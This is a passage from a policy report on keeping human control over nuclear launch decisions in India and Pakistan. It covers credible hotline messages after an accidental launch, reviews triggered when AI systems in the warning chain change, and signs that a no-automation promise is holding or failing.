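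India's hotline message might still arrive after the missile. Pakistan said it had less than a minute to judge an incoming BrahMos in 2025, which is too little time for any hotline to help. A late message could still stop Pakistan from treating the crash as the start of a larger attack, but only if Pakistan believed it, and a surprise attacker might send the same message. India would therefore need to back the message with a step that an attacker would avoid, such as grounding its strike aircraft where Pakistani radar could confirm it.

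If software had contributed to the launch, India would also have had to decide whether the same fault could occur elsewhere. A faulty update may affect every site that installed it, whereas a faulty cable in a missile battery endangers only one. The rule should require the sender to say, within a day or so, whether it has suspended similar systems.

### Review when the systems change

A promise can lose its meaning without anyone deciding to break it. Suppose officers check every machine-written assessment in the first year. In the second year, a better model makes fewer mistakes and the check becomes a formality. In the third, the staff is cut because the check seems to find nothing, though the official policy has never changed.

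The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2026 Pakistan summary suggests adding shorter, more frequent reviews of single technologies to the occasional review of a whole nuclear force. It gives the AI part of the American review as an example, because the technology has changed so much since 2024. Certain events should trigger a short review automatically, such as a new or retrained model in the chain between sensor and leader, a cut in the number of people who check its output, or a false alarm that reached senior officers. Each government could then tell the other that it had held a review and whether the promise still covered the new system, without naming the system.

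The parties also need a way to amend the text. They could agree to review the list of systems every two years, with the old list staying in force until they agree on a new one. Without that rule, a government that disliked the promise could end it by letting the review date pass.

### Signs that a promise is holding or failing

A rival will rarely see a breach directly. It will have to infer one from small signs, most of which also have innocent explanations.

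| What to watch | Promise kept | Promise eroding | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official wording | A new leader repeats it in full | "Control" becomes "involvement", or officials stop mentioning it | A leader announces or threatens automatic launch |
| Crews and exercises | People practise rejecting false warnings | Fewer people, shorter checks, exercises in which the machine is always right | A launch post operates with nobody able to withhold the order |
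| Reviews and reports | They appear on time and after major changes | Delays, or reports that copy the previous text | The government says that a review found prohibited systems and keeps them |
| Contacts | Duty officers answer quickly and admit faults | Late or empty replies | A state knowingly denies an accident, or uses the channel to deceive |

The last entry in the table would break any duty to notify honestly, but a state could do it and still keep people in charge of every launch. A government should be clear about which promise it thinks the other state has broken, because the right response depends on which one it is.

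The formula for signals also applies to bad news. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.83 chance that its rival is sincere, and the rival then skips an annual meeting. If sincere states skip one meeting in three and insincere ones skip two in three, the government should lower its estimate to 0.71. A second missed meeting should lower it to 0.56, unless both had the same cause, such as a dispute over Taiwan. One cancelled meeting is a reason to ask questions, but photographs of an empty launch post with its systems running would justify a much stronger response, because a state that was keeping its promise would hardly ever leave a post like that.

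A government that notices a sign that its rival is automating its nuclear forces should first ask about it privately and say what evidence would settle the matter. If the answer is poor, it can suspend a reciprocal step that is easy to restore, such as its own briefings. It should not respond by automating its own forces, because that would give the rival a reason to automate even if it had not been doing so.
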